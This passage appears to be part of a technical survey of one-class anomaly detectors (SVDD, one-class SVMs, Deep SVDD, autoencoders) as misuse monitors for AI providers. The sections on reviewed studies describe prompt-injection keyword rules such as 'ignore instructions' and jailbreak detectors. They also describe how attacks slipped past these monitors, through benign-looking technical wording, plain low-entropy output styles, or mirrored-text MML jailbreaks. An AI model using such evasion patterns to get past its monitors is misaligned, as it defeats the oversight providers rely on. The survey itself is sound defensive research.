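The kernel equals 1 when two requests are identical and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The width $s$ determines how quickly it falls. Software often uses the parameter $\gamma = 1/s^2$ instead, so a large $\gamma$ means a narrow kernel.

With this kernel $K(z, z)$ is always 1, and the only part of the distance formula that still depends on the new request is the middle term. The test then simplifies to accepting $z$ when

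$$f(z) = \sum_i \alpha_i K(z, x_i) \ge \rho$$

where $\rho$ is a constant that training determines. Each support vector adds a bump to $f$, with height $\alpha_i$ and width $s$, and the monitor accepts requests wherever the bumps add up to at least $\rho$. If the bumps are narrow enough, $f$ drops below $\rho$ between two groups of examples, and the accepted region splits.

Four benign examples on a line, at 0, 1, 5 and 6, illustrate this. They form two modes with a gap between them. The table gives the results of fitting SVDD to them with three kernel widths, leaving no examples outside the region.

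| Width $s$ | $\rho$ | $f$ at 0.5 | $f$ at 3 | Accepted region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Almost nothing except the four examples |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0 to 1 and 5 to 6 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0 to 6 |

At width 1, the single sphere in kernel space gives two regions on the line, one for each mode. At width 0.1, the monitor overfits its examples and flags a request at 0.5 even though benign examples lie on both sides of it. At width 5, it accepts every request in the gap between the modes. It also gives the midpoint, where no customer has sent a request, a higher $f$ than any benign example, and so ranks it as more normal than all of them.

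Tax and Duin observed similar behaviour with 20 points drawn from two clusters in two dimensions. As they raised the width from 0.5 to 12.5, the number of support vectors fell and the boundary became more like a plain sphere. They also worked out that with a very small width, every example gets a weight of $1/N$, and $f$ becomes an average of equal bumps, a standard density estimate known as a Parzen estimate. With a very large width, the problem turns back into fitting a plain sphere in the original space.

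*Support Vector Clustering* (Ben-Hur, Horn and colleagues, 2001) uses this splitting to find clusters. The method fits one sphere with a Gaussian kernel, maps it back to the original space, and treats each separate piece as a cluster. Varying the kernel width shows the data at coarser or finer scales. A provider monitoring for misuse therefore doesn't need to decide in advance how many modes the benign population has, but its choice of width determines the number indirectly.

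The kernel width is also the same everywhere. Requests to translate short messages may form a tight clump while coding requests spread over a large area. A width that suits the translations could break the coding region into fragments, and one that suits the coding requests could make the boundary accept unfamiliar requests in a wide margin around the translations. One response is multi-sphere SVDD, which fits a separate sphere to each mode.

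### The one-class SVM and the meaning of ν

The one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM) dates from the same year as SVDD. Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues (1999), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, wanted a simple region that a new example from the same source would fall outside with no more than a chosen probability. Their method looks for a plane in kernel space that separates most of the benign examples from the origin and lies as far from the origin as possible:

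$$\min_{w,\,\xi,\,\rho} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + \frac{1}{\nu N}\sum_i \xi_i - \rho \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot \varphi(x_i) \ge \rho - \xi_i, \quad \xi_i \ge 0$$

Here $w$ is a vector perpendicular to the plane, and the plane's distance from the origin is $\rho / \|w\|$. The provider chooses $\nu$ between 0 and 1.

Solving this with multipliers, as before, gives $w = \sum_i \alpha_i \varphi(x_i)$. The weights $\alpha_i$ again add up to 1, and none can exceed $1/(\nu N)$. The dual problem is to minimise $\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} \alpha_i \alpha_j K(x_i, x_j)$, and the monitor accepts $z$ when $\sum_i \alpha_i K(z, x_i) \ge \rho$.

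With a Gaussian kernel, this is the same monitor as SVDD. Because $K(x_i, x_i) = 1$, the SVDD dual becomes

$$\max_{\alpha} \; 1 - \sum_{i,j} \alpha_i \alpha_j K(x_i, x_j)$$

and the weights that maximise it are those that minimise the one-class SVM's dual. The limits on the weights match if $C = 1/(\nu N)$, and both tests compare the same sum with a constant.

Geometrically, the two methods coincide for a Gaussian kernel because it places every transformed example on a sphere of radius 1 centered at the origin, and a plane and a second sphere both cut a round cap from that surface. The methods differ for kernels where $K(x, x)$ varies, including the plain inner product on data of varying length. If the provider first scales every embedding to length 1, they coincide for the plain inner product too.

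The parameter $\nu$ is easier to interpret than $C$. It is an upper bound on the share of training examples left outside and a lower bound on the share that are support vectors. Both bounds follow from the limits on the weights. With 1,200 benign examples and $\nu = 0.05$, for example, no weight can exceed $1/60$. Every example left outside has the full weight of $1/60$, and the weights add up to 1, so at most 60 examples (5%) can be outside. There must also be at least 60 support vectors, because the weights of fewer could not add up to 1.

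This bound applies only to the training examples. In the table above, width 0.1 leaves no training example outside the boundary, but the monitor would flag nearly every new request. Tax and Duin estimate false alarms better by leaving out one training example at a time. Removing an example that isn't a support vector doesn't change the boundary, so the monitor would still accept it. If the removed example is a support vector, the boundary can shrink, and the monitor would then probably flag that example. The fraction of training examples that are support vectors therefore estimates the false positive rate.

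Tax and Duin suggest choosing the width by looking at the share of support vectors, which estimates the false positive rate. The provider would increase the width if the share is above the rate it can tolerate, and decrease it if the share is below. The estimate assumes that future benign use resembles the training examples. Tax and Duin also point out that the provider can't similarly estimate how much misuse the monitor will miss without making assumptions about what misuse looks like.

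### Adding known misuse

A provider that has confirmed some misuse can use it to adjust the boundary. Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, extended the method to such negative examples. For each misuse example $x_l$, the constraint is reversed to

$$\|x_l - a\|^2 \ge R^2 - \xi_l$$

and a second constant sets the price of leaving misuse inside. The centre becomes the weighted sum of the benign examples minus a weighted sum of the misuse examples.

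In the earlier example with benign points at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1), the provider might learn that a request at (1, −0.5) was misuse. The original circle accepts this request. The smallest circle that contains the benign points without having the misuse in its interior has centre (1, 0.75) and radius 1.25. The points (0, 0) and (2, 0) now have weights of 1.25 each, and the misuse has a weight of −1.5.

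Excluding this one request makes the circle larger, because the circle must move away from the request and grow to keep the benign points inside. Its top rises from a height of 1 to 2, so the monitor accepts a request at (1, 1.9) that it would previously have flagged. With a Gaussian kernel, each misuse example instead subtracts a bump from $f$, which lowers $f$ mainly near that example. This helps catch repeats and close variants of known misuse, but does little to catch misuse elsewhere in the accepted region.

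### Training cost and sensitivity to settings

Training SVDD requires comparing benign examples with one another, which takes a lot of time and memory for large datasets. Chu, Tsang and Kwok, in *Scaling up Support Vector Data Description by Using Core-Sets*, give the running time of the standard solution as proportional to $N^3$. At that rate, training on the roughly 206,000 examples that Chen and colleagues pooled for each language model would take about five million times as long as training on 1,200. The table of similarities between all pairs would have more than 42 billion entries.

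There are ways to reduce the computation. Platt and colleagues solve the one-class SVM by adjusting the weights of two examples at a time. Chu and colleagues build on core-sets, small subsets whose enclosing sphere is close to that of the full data. Standard methods also have to start again whenever new data arrive. The algorithm in *Fast Incremental SVDD Learning Algorithm with the Gaussian Kernel* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) updates the existing solution instead, which would suit a provider that adds new benign examples every day.

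Scoring can be slow as well, because the monitor compares each new request with every support vector. With 206,000 examples and $\nu = 0.05$, there would be at least 10,300 support vectors.

The results depend on several settings, and the provider has no labelled misuse to tune them on. Tax and Duin found that the exact value of $C$ mattered little in practice. The width matters much more, as the four-point example shows, and a suitable width depends on how many numbers describe each request and how the provider scales them.

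Suppose the provider scales each number to have a standard deviation of 1 and sets $\gamma$ to 0.1. If the numbers vary independently, two random benign requests described by seven numbers have an average squared distance of 14. Two requests that far apart have a similarity of $e^{-1.4}$, or about 0.25. With an embedding of 1,024 numbers, the average squared distance is 2,048, and the similarity at that distance is below $10^{-88}$. Each benign example would then be alone in its region, as in the first row of the table.

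*Review of Domain-Based Novelty Detection Using One Class Support Vector Machine* (Hussein and Anwar, 2025) lists sensitivity to settings, difficult optimisation and poor adaptation to changing data among the persistent problems of both methods. Many of the variants it reviews are meant to make the boundary less sensitive to outliers, for example by giving less weight to training examples in sparse areas. Others use search algorithms to choose the settings. Deep SVDD instead trains a neural network to produce the features in which it fits the sphere.

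### Privileged users in server logs

Security researchers used these methods to look for misuse before language models became common. *Tracing Privilege Misuse Through Behavioral Anomaly Detection in Geometric Spaces* (Duessel, Dietrich and colleagues, 2020) applied SVDD, called a one-class SVM in the paper, to the audit logs of a Windows server to detect administrators and other trusted users who abuse their access.

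The logs came from a company with more than 5,000 employees and covered 11,606 sessions by 178 users over about seven weeks. Each session is a sequence of events identified by number, such as 4624 for logging on and 4688 for starting a process. In the simplest version, the researchers counted how often each event occurred in a session and used the counts as the session's position. Other versions also recorded the time of each event or its details, such as the name of the program.

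They fitted a separate model to each user and reported results for two of them, a technical user with 5,230 sessions and a non-technical user with 531. To simulate misuse, they acted out 15 scenarios three times each, including disabling the antivirus software, copying a password file to a USB drive and deleting the audit log.

Simple event counts separated the misuse from both users' normal sessions almost perfectly, with a false positive rate of at most 1.5%. With an average of 232 sessions a day, that is fewer than four false alarms a day. The models most often missed the scenario in which an administrator gave admin rights to an ordinary user during an approved shutdown. These sessions were short and looked much like normal ones. One undetected session logged only five events, four of them routine.

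Plain spheres worked better than Gaussian kernels in tuning on these counts. Duessel and colleagues warn that a plain sphere around multimodal data may include outliers from the sparse areas between modes. But one person's sessions on one server may form a single mode, and then a sphere would be enough. A sphere could also be enough for a monitor with a model for each customer, if each customer used the assistant for only a few kinds of task.

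The near-perfect results probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. The researchers recorded the misuse on a separate Windows 7 test machine and then changed the names and times to match the company's server. The models may therefore have relied partly on differences between the two machines.

The tests on artificial data were harder. When simulated misuse repeated a user's normal events four hours later in the day, simple counts caught none of it without false alarms, while counts that included the time caught 63%. When the misuse changed the details of events, including those details raised detection from 0% to 40%. On the real logs, however, including them worsened the results for the non-technical user.

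### A one-class SVM alongside security rules

Alshammari and Alsaleh (2026), in *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks in Generative AI Systems*, used a one-class SVM to monitor Phi-3 Mini, a small language model. Their three-layer system checks traffic to the model for prompt injection, which is text written to override a model's instructions. It sends alerts to the same software that a company's security team uses to monitor its other computers.

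The first layer checks for suspicious keywords. The second applies four expert-written rules to patterns over 60 seconds, such as more than three phrases like "ignore instructions", or a refusal rate far above normal. The third is a one-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel, $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\nu = 0.05$, trained on 1,200 benign interactions. Seven numbers describe each interaction: its token count, the entropy of the reply, whether the model refused, the response time, the number of keyword matches, a score from another detector, and a risk score.

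Alshammari and Alsaleh tested the system on 900 malicious prompts from the CySecBench collection and 200 benign ones from Alpaca, adding one layer at a time.

| Layers in use | Malicious prompts flagged | TPR | Benign prompts flagged | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 486 | 54% | 6 | 3% |
| Keywords and rules | 567 | 63% | 14 | 7% |
| Keywords, rules and one-class SVM | 729 | 81% | 22 | 11% |

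The one-class SVM caught 162 malicious prompts that the other layers missed, twice the 81 that the rules had added, and it added as many false alarms as the rules did. The rule that detects unusual refusal rates accounted for 41 of those 81.

In 74% of the cases that only the one-class SVM caught, the reply had unusually high entropy and took unusually long. The SVM was therefore mostly detecting odd behaviour by the model, which it could do only after the model had replied. This let it catch prompts with no suspicious keywords, including some that attackers had encoded to hide their meaning.

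Attackers can also avoid producing these signs. Alshammari and Alsaleh reviewed 30 of the malicious prompts that the full system missed and found two main patterns. Some were worded as legitimate technical questions and received replies of normal length and speed. Others told the model to answer in a plain style, such as one with minimal punctuation, which lowered the entropy of a harmful reply from about 4.8 bits to 2.1. The study did not test attackers who optimised their prompts against the detector.

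The one-class SVM is trained only on benign examples, but it also relies on the keyword count and the other detector's score, which both depend on earlier knowledge of attacks. It is unclear how many of the 162 detections it would have made without the count and the score.

The training examples, benign test prompts and malicious prompts came from three different sources, so the SVM may have responded partly to differences between the sources. With only 200 benign test prompts, the true false positive rate for similar prompts could plausibly be between about 7% and 16%. Alshammari and Alsaleh caution that the thresholds and results may not apply to other models or kinds of work, because reply lengths, response times and refusal rates vary.

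Even an 11% false-positive rate would overwhelm most security teams. Alshammari and Alsaleh estimate that a service with 10,000 queries a day would have about 110 false alerts a month, but if nearly all the queries are benign, it would have about 1,100 a day. At the 15 minutes they allow for each alert, reviewing them would take 275 hours a day, or about 34 people working full time. The one-class SVM alone would produce about 400 of those daily alerts.

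## Learning the features and the boundary together

With kernel SVDD, the provider chooses the features and the kernel, and training only fits a sphere around the transformed examples. Deep SVDD instead fixes the centre of the sphere in advance and trains a neural network to map benign examples close to it. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *Deep One-Class Classification*, partly because kernel methods rely on hand-made features and scale badly to large datasets.

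### Pulling benign inputs towards a centre

Let $\phi(x; W)$ be the list of numbers that a network with weights $W$ produces for an input $x$, and let $c$ be the fixed centre. The simpler version, one-class Deep SVDD, minimises the average squared distance from the centre:

$$\min_{W} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|\phi(x_i; W) - c\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell} \|W^{\ell}\|^2$$

The last term, weight decay, sums the squared weights in every layer $\ell$ and keeps them small. After training, the anomaly score of a new input is its squared distance from the centre, $s(x) = \|\phi(x; W) - c\|^2$. To bring all the benign examples close to $c$, the network has to respond to what they have in common and ignore how they differ. An input that lacks the common features should then land further away.

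The soft-boundary version also learns a radius $R$ and penalises only the examples outside it. If $d_i$ is the squared distance of example $i$ from the centre, the loss to minimise is

$$R^2 + \frac{1}{\nu N}\sum_{i} \max(0,\; d_i - R^2) + \text{weight decay}$$

As in the one-class SVM, $\nu$ limits the share of training examples left outside.

Ruff and colleagues first train an autoencoder (described below) on the benign data and use part of it as the initial network. They pass the data through this network once and fix $c$ at the average output. They then train the network on small batches of data to reduce the loss. In the soft-boundary version, they also recompute the best radius every five passes through the data. Training time grows in proportion to the number of batches. Scoring needs only the network and the centre, whereas a kernel method has to store its support vectors.

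In their main tests, they treated one class of pictures, such as the digit 3, as normal and the other nine classes in the dataset as anomalies. They repeated this for every class in MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). In a third test, the normal class was stop signs and the anomalies were 20 stop signs altered to fool a classifier. The table gives AUROC, averaged over the ten classes for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

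| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Altered stop signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SVDD | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Isolation forest | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Autoencoder | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Soft-boundary Deep SVDD | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| One-class Deep SVDD | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

Learning the features did not improve average performance over kernel SVDD on photographs. The comparison slightly favoured kernel SVDD, because Ruff and colleagues chose its kernel width using some labelled test pictures. Each normal class was also fairly uniform, so these results are weak evidence about a population as varied as an assistant's users.

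### Why the network can collapse

The loss is lowest when the network outputs $c$ for every input. Benign examples and misuse are then all at distance zero from the centre, so the distance can't separate them. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse.

The problem appears even in a network with a single weight $w$ and a bias term $b$, a constant added to every output. Let $\phi(x) = wx + b$, and suppose the benign inputs are 1, 2 and 3. If the network starts with $w = 1$ and $b = 0$, its first outputs are also 1, 2 and 3, so the centre is 2 and the average squared distance is 0.67. Training then lowers $w$ to 0 and raises $b$ to 2, which makes every output 2 and the loss 0. An input of 100 also produces 2, so its anomaly score is 0.

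Without the bias term, the network is $\phi(x) = wx$ and has no such solution. Setting $w$ to 0 makes every output 0 and gives a loss of 4. Ignoring weight decay, the best weight is 6/7, which gives a loss of 0.57. With that weight, an input of 100 scores about 7,000.

The same thing can happen in a deep network if any hidden layer has a bias term. Training can set that layer's weights to zero, which makes its output constant for all inputs, and the later layers can then map this constant to $c$. Ruff and colleagues therefore remove all bias terms. They also avoid activation functions with a non-zero upper or lower limit, such as the sigmoid, because a unit pushed to that limit gives nearly the same output for every input and so acts as a bias.

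Fixing the centre $c$ prevents another form of collapse. If training could move $c$, it could set all the weights to zero and move $c$ to the network's constant output. For the same reason, the fixed centre must not be the output of a network whose weights are all zero.

These rules don't always work in practice. In *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification*, Chong, Ruff and colleagues (2020) adapted a large pretrained image network and found that standard Deep SVDD still collapsed when the learning rate, the size of each training step, was 0.01 or 0.1. At a lower rate, networks with bias terms (AUROC 0.677 on CIFAR-10) did about as well as those without (0.679). But Chong and colleagues kept the version of each network that did best on validation data containing anomalies. A provider with no labelled misuse could not choose when to stop training this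 way, though it could watch for the network's outputs for benign inputs becoming nearly identical.

Chong and colleagues proposed two additions to the loss that discourage collapse and let the network keep its bias terms. One adds a temporary layer that tries to predict random yes-or-no labels, which the training program redraws at every step. The task is impossible, but attempting it pushes the outputs apart in constantly changing directions. The other addition penalises a batch of outputs if their average variance $v$ falls below a threshold $d$:

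$$\max\{0,\; d - v\}$$

The threshold starts at 0.1 and falls tenfold every three passes through the data.

On CIFAR-10 pictures with random strokes drawn over them, the random labels raised AUROC from 0.857 to 0.913, although results without the labels varied by about 0.07 between runs. The variance penalty helped on a collection of photographs but did worse than standard Deep SVDD on paintings. Both versions still collapsed at the higher learning rates. Keeping $d$ constant prevented this, but a threshold strict enough to do so could severely limit what the network learned.

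Another remedy is to make the network's output useful for a second task. *DASVDD* (2021), by Hojjati and Armanfard, combines the sphere with an autoencoder, which has to rebuild each input from the network's output. The autoencoder can't do this if all outputs are the same. In a test on one CIFAR-10 class, the centre and the bias terms were both trainable, and the network did not collapse.

### Variants that learn from known anomalies

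Recent versions of Deep SVDD train on labelled anomalies as well as benign data. They build on *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019), in which Ruff's group added labelled anomalies to the loss. Training pulls normal examples towards the centre and pushes the anomalies away from it, without requiring the anomalies to resemble one another.

*Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, March 2026) adds a margin between normal examples and known anomalies. The method uses two spheres with the same centre. Normal examples should lie inside the inner sphere, of radius $R$, and known anomalies outside the outer sphere, of radius $\sqrt{R^2 + \rho^2}$. The loss contains $R^2 - \nu\rho^2$ and penalties for examples on the wrong side, so training shrinks the inner sphere and widens the gap. A collapsed network, which maps every example to the centre,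 would incur a penalty for each anomaly. Collapse therefore no longer gives the lowest loss if the network can separate the two groups.

The claim of interpretability rests on a rewriting of the distance formula:

$$\|\phi(x) - c\|^2 - R^2 = \|\phi(x)\|^2 + w \cdot \phi(x) + b, \qquad w = -2c, \quad b = \|c\|^2 - R^2$$

The centre and radius thus become the weights and bias of a final layer, which the network learns along with its other layers. When $\phi$ has two dimensions, Yang and colleagues can plot the sphere and the examples around it. The plot makes the boundary easier to inspect, but a reviewer could not learn from it what the features mean or why a particular request scored highly.

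Yang and colleagues tested the method on three image collections, three tables of network and medical data, and two artificial datasets. None of these involves AI misuse. On CIFAR-10, its average AUROC was 0.834, compared with 0.648 for Deep SVDD. But they trained their method on 10% of the anomalous data, from the same classes as the test anomalies. The Deep SVDD figures are identical to those Ruff and colleagues published in 2018 for a network trained without anomalies. The comparison therefore does not show how well the method would detect a new kind of anomaly.

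The severity-weighted version, in *Severity-Regularized Deep Support Vector Data Description with Application to Intrusion Detection* (2025), treats some anomalies as more important than others. It adds a term to the soft-boundary loss for each type $k$ of known anomaly:

$$\frac{\Omega_k}{M_k}\sum_{j=1}^{M_k} \max\{0,\; m_k + R^2 - \|\phi(x_j^{(k)}; W) - c\|^2\}$$

$M_k$ is the number of examples of that type, and $m_k$ is how far beyond the sphere they should lie. The weight $\Omega_k$ sets how heavily to penalize examples that fall short of that distance. A provider could weight help with malware more heavily than spam.

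The tests used artificial data and recordings of programs' requests to a Linux operating system, some made during attacks. The attacks were computer intrusions, not misuse of an AI system. The severe type was an attack that creates a new user account, which can give an intruder lasting access.

| Method | Severe attacks caught | Other attacks caught | Normal sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SVDD | 90% | 84% | 35% |
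| Deep SVDD | 14% | 14% | 5% |
| Deep SVDD with labelled attacks, equal weights | 81% | 84% | 4% |
| Deep SVDD with labelled attacks, severity weights | 95% | 96% | 4% |

Most of the improvement over Deep SVDD came from the labelled attacks, which belonged to the same families as the test attacks. The effect of the severity weights is harder to judge because detection of the other attacks also rose, from 84% to 96%, even though their weight had fallen from 1 to 0.1. The lower weight does not explain that increase, so tuning or chance may account for part of the difference.

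### Detecting anomalies by reconstruction

Autoencoders are the main alternative to Deep SVDD. An autoencoder has two parts: an encoder that compresses the input into a short list of numbers, and a decoder that tries to rebuild the input from that list. Training on benign data minimises the difference between each input $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and the anomaly score is the remaining error:

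$$s(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2$$

This works because the autoencoder compresses its input. Suppose two numbers describe each request, and in benign use the second is always twice the first, as in (1, 2) and (3, 6). An autoencoder that compresses each pair to one number can keep the first and double it to recover the second. If a new request is (3, 1), the autoencoder rebuilds it as (3, 6), and the squared error is 25.

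Training an autoencoder doesn't require bringing benign examples together. It can rebuild coding and translation requests equally well while keeping them far apart, so varied benign use is less of a problem in principle. But the provider has to choose how much the autoencoder compresses its input. If there is no compression, it can copy every input, including misuse, with zero error, and if there is too much, it can only reproduce something close to the average benign example. Ruff and colleagues point out that the right amount is hard to find without labelled anomalies. An autoencoder may also accurately rebuild misuse that combines familiar features in familiar ways.

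### The Safety Pattern Auto-Encoder

*Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applied reconstruction to image-and-text models. Its Safety Pattern Auto-Encoder reconstructs a short list of probabilities that the input is unsafe, one for each layer of the model, rather than the image, the text or the model's activations.

A separate linear classifier produces each probability. At layer $l$, it takes the activation $e^l$ at the last token of the input and computes

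$$C_l(e^l) = \text{sigmoid}(w_l \cdot e^l + b_l)$$

where the sigmoid function converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Liang and colleagues trained these classifiers on 100 pairs of safe and unsafe inputs. The safe questions came from a visual reasoning dataset, GQA, and the unsafe ones from AdvBench, with a generated picture to match each text. They kept only the layers whose classifier was at least 90% accurate on another 100 pairs.

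Liang and colleagues then trained the auto-encoder on the lists from 320 safe inputs. They set the threshold at the 90th percentile of the scores for about 100 other safe inputs, so it should flag roughly 10% of similar safe inputs. For the model LLaVA, the threshold was 0.253.

The training data contained no jailbreaks. Liang and colleagues still expected the detector to catch them, because an attack that changes the model's final answer may leave traces in earlier layers. On average, the attacks produced probabilities between those of safe inputs and plainly harmful ones. The table compares the detector with the best of five others on six kinds of jailbreak.

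| Model | AUROC | Best other detector's AUROC | Jailbreaks caught at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.982 | 0.823 | 48.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.984 | 0.941 | 76.4% |
| CogVLM | 0.971 | 0.829 | 71.7% |

At a 1% false positive rate, the detector caught no MML attacks on any of the three models, even though its AUROC on these attacks was between 0.88 and 0.96. MML attacks hide a request in mirrored text and a scrambled list of words. On LLaVA, they all scored between about 0.44 and 0.54, well above most safe inputs. But a few safe inputs scored as high as 0.75, so the threshold that flagged only 1% of safe inputs was higher than every MML attack's score.

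*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) is almost certainly another version of the study in the *Unseen* paper. Its five authors are all among the *Unseen* paper's six. The two papers have nearly identical titles, describe the same classifiers and auto-encoder, use the same equations and test the same three models. The *Unseen* paper is fuller, with a sixth attack and more checks. The two should count as one piece of evidence.

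The tests in the *Unknown* and *Unseen* papers differ mainly in their safe inputs. The *Unknown* paper's main results use safe inputs from SEED-Bench and give an average AUROC of 0.9999 for all three models. With safe inputs from MM-Vet2, a harder collection, the average falls to between 0.968 and 0.982, close to the *Unseen* paper's main results. On LLaVA, the average reconstruction error was about 11 times as high for MM-Vet2 as for SEED-Bench. The near-perfect figure therefore depends on easy safe inputs. The discussion of false alarms below covers how the auto-encoder handles other unfamiliar benign data.

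The classifiers matter more than the auto-encoder. When Liang and colleagues gave the auto-encoder the raw activations from all layers instead of the classifiers' probabilities, its AUROC fell to between 0.15 and 0.48. An AUROC below 0.5 means the auto-encoder tended to reconstruct jailbreaks better than safe inputs. This may be because the safe test inputs came from a different dataset from the training inputs, so the reconstruction error may have reflected the change of dataset more than the attack.

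Like FrameShield and MTK, the method thus depends on labelled harmful data for its success. The source of that data seems to matter little, since replacing AdvBench with HarmBench left the average AUROC at about 0.98. It is unclear how much the auto-encoder adds. In the *Unseen* paper, a simpler rule that flagged an input if any layer's probability was unusually high had an AUROC of about 0.86 to 0.88. But a single unusual layer can trigger that rule, so a plain average of the probabilities would be a fairer comparison.

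### Whether one centre discards too much

Deep SVDD's training rewards the network for ignoring whatever varies among benign requests. Suppose two numbers describe each request: its topic and how heavily the user disguises its purpose. Among benign requests, the first ranges from −3 to 3 and the second is always 1. If the centre is 2, a network without bias terms can ignore the topic and output twice the second number, which places every benign request exactly on the centre.

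This network would give a score of 36 to a heavily disguised request whose second number is 4. But it would give a score of 0 to an undisguised request on a topic at 50, far outside anything in the benign data. If misuse differs from benign use mainly in topic, the squeezing removes the evidence. The squeezing removes irrelevant variation if misuse differs from benign use in ways that benign requests rarely differ from one another. FrameShield depends on a similar assumption when it leaves out the directions that hold 80% of the benign variation.

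Benign examples can also leave part of the sphere empty even when their average distance is small. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) includes a plot of a Deep SVDD sphere with a large empty space inside it. Misuse that landed there would count as normal, as it would in the gaps between modes in a plain sphere.

Deep SVDD had mixed results in image tests with more varied normal data. Chong and colleagues trained a single detector on photographs from every class in the VOC2012 collection. When they made anomalies by cutting pictures into quarters and shuffling the pieces, Deep SVDD had an AUROC of 0.656, compared with 0.788 for a method that learns to recognise geometric changes. When they drew strokes over the pictures instead, Deep SVDD did better than that method, with 0.736 against 0.667. One centre could still detect anomalies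 when the normal data was varied, but how well it did so depended on which kinds of anomaly the features still captured.

Deep SVDD looks less promising for language models. In a comparison covered later, it scored close to chance on their activations. A loss computed only on benign data doesn't train the network to preserve the difference between a security tester's request and an intruder's. With a separate centre for each kind of benign use, the network could at least keep coding apart from translation, but it could still erase differences within each.

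## Several regions: spheres, mixtures and neighbourhoods

A monitor can use several regions instead of one to represent a varied benign population. The division can be coarse, such as one sphere for coding and another for translation, or so fine that each benign example has its own small sphere.

### Fitting several spheres together

Multi-sphere SVDD is the most direct extension of SVDD. In the version that Blanco, Espejo and colleagues (2025) present in *A Mathematical Optimization Approach to Multisphere Support Vector Data Description*, the provider chooses the number of spheres $p$ in advance. The method then solves

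$$\min \; \sum_{j=1}^{p} R_j^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x_i - a_j\|^2 \le R_j^2 + \xi_i \;\text{ whenever } z_{ij} = 1$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is 1 if example $i$ belongs to sphere $j$ and 0 otherwise, and every example belongs to exactly one sphere. The monitor accepts a new request if it lies inside at least one sphere and flags it otherwise.

If the provider already knew which examples belonged together, fitting each sphere would be an ordinary SVDD problem. But 1,200 examples can be assigned to five spheres in $5^{1200}$ ways. Some earlier methods alternate between fitting the spheres and reassigning the examples. Others cluster the data first and then fit the spheres. Blanco and colleagues call these approaches heuristic, because neither is guaranteed to find the best solution. Their method searches over assignments and spheres together, and they report that it is more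 accurate and more robust than an alternating method. Exact searches like this usually become slow as the data grow, so the method may not be practical for tens of thousands of prompts.

For the four benign examples at 0, 1, 5 and 6 on a line, with $C = 1$, a single sphere has its centre at 3 and a squared radius of 9, so it accepts everything in the gap between 1 and 5. Two spheres have centres at 0.5 and 5.5 and squared radii of 0.25 each, and they reject a request at 3. The objective falls from 9 to 0.5. Three spheres would lower it to 0.25, and one sphere per example would lower it to 0, so the provider can't choose $p$ by minimising the objective.

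Each sphere, like a single sphere, shrinks to a point if it has fewer than $1/C$ examples, so rare kinds of benign use can be left uncovered. With $C = 0.02$, a group of 30 legitimate chemistry requests would get a sphere of radius zero, and the monitor would flag nearly all similar requests unless another sphere covered them. Raising $C$ allows smaller groups to keep a usable sphere but also gives stray examples more influence.

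### Discovering groups while training a network

Ghafoori and Leckie's Deep Multi-sphere SVDD (2020) places several spheres in the output space of a neural network. Hu, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *One-class Text Classification with Multi-modal Deep Support Vector Data Description*, write its loss as

$$\frac{1}{\nu N}\sum_i \max\left(0,\; \|\phi(x_i) - c_{i^*}\|^2 - R_{i^*}^2\right) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k^2 + \text{weight decay}$$

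where $c_{i^*}$ is the centre nearest to example $i$. The method needs no labels for the kinds of benign use, and the number of spheres $K$ changes during training.

Assigning each example only to its nearest centre makes early mistakes hard to undo. Hu and colleagues therefore spread each example over all the centres. If $d_{ij}$ is the squared distance from example $i$ to centre $j$, the weight of that centre is

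$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(-d_{ik}/\tau)}$$

With squared distances of 1 and 4 and $\tau = 1$, the nearer centre has a weight of 0.95 and the other has 0.05. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the nearest centre takes all the weight and the method becomes Deep Multi-sphere SVDD. With only one centre, it becomes Deep SVDD.

This method did better than a single sphere on two collections of news articles and forum posts. It improved further when Hu and colleagues added unrelated text as a stand-in for anomalies.

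The parameter $\nu$ is less useful with several spheres. In the weighted version, it no longer limits the share of training examples left outside, except when all the centres have equal weight. With nearest-centre assignment, it does limit the total, but each sphere can leave out up to $\nu N/K$ examples, however many are assigned to it. With 1,200 examples, $\nu = 0.05$ and six spheres, each sphere can leave out up to ten, which is at most about 3% of a group of 300 but could be all of a group of eight.

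### Using labelled groups of benign use

A provider may already know what kinds of benign use it has, for instance because customers sign up for different products. It could also use the groups that a system like Clio finds as labels. Pérez-Carrasco, Cabrera-Vives and colleagues (2023) designed *Multi-Class Deep SVDD* for labelled groups. Each group $j$ has its own centre $c_j$, and training minimises

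$$\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{1}{N_j}\sum_{i:\,y_i = j} \|\phi(x_i) - c_j\|^2 + \text{weight decay}$$

where $y_i$ is the label of example $i$ and $N_j$ is the size of group $j$. Dividing by $N_j$ gives 50 chemistry requests as much total weight as 50,000 coding requests, which helps rare groups. The anomaly score is the squared distance to the nearest centre:

$$s(x) = \min_j \|\phi(x) - c_j\|^2$$

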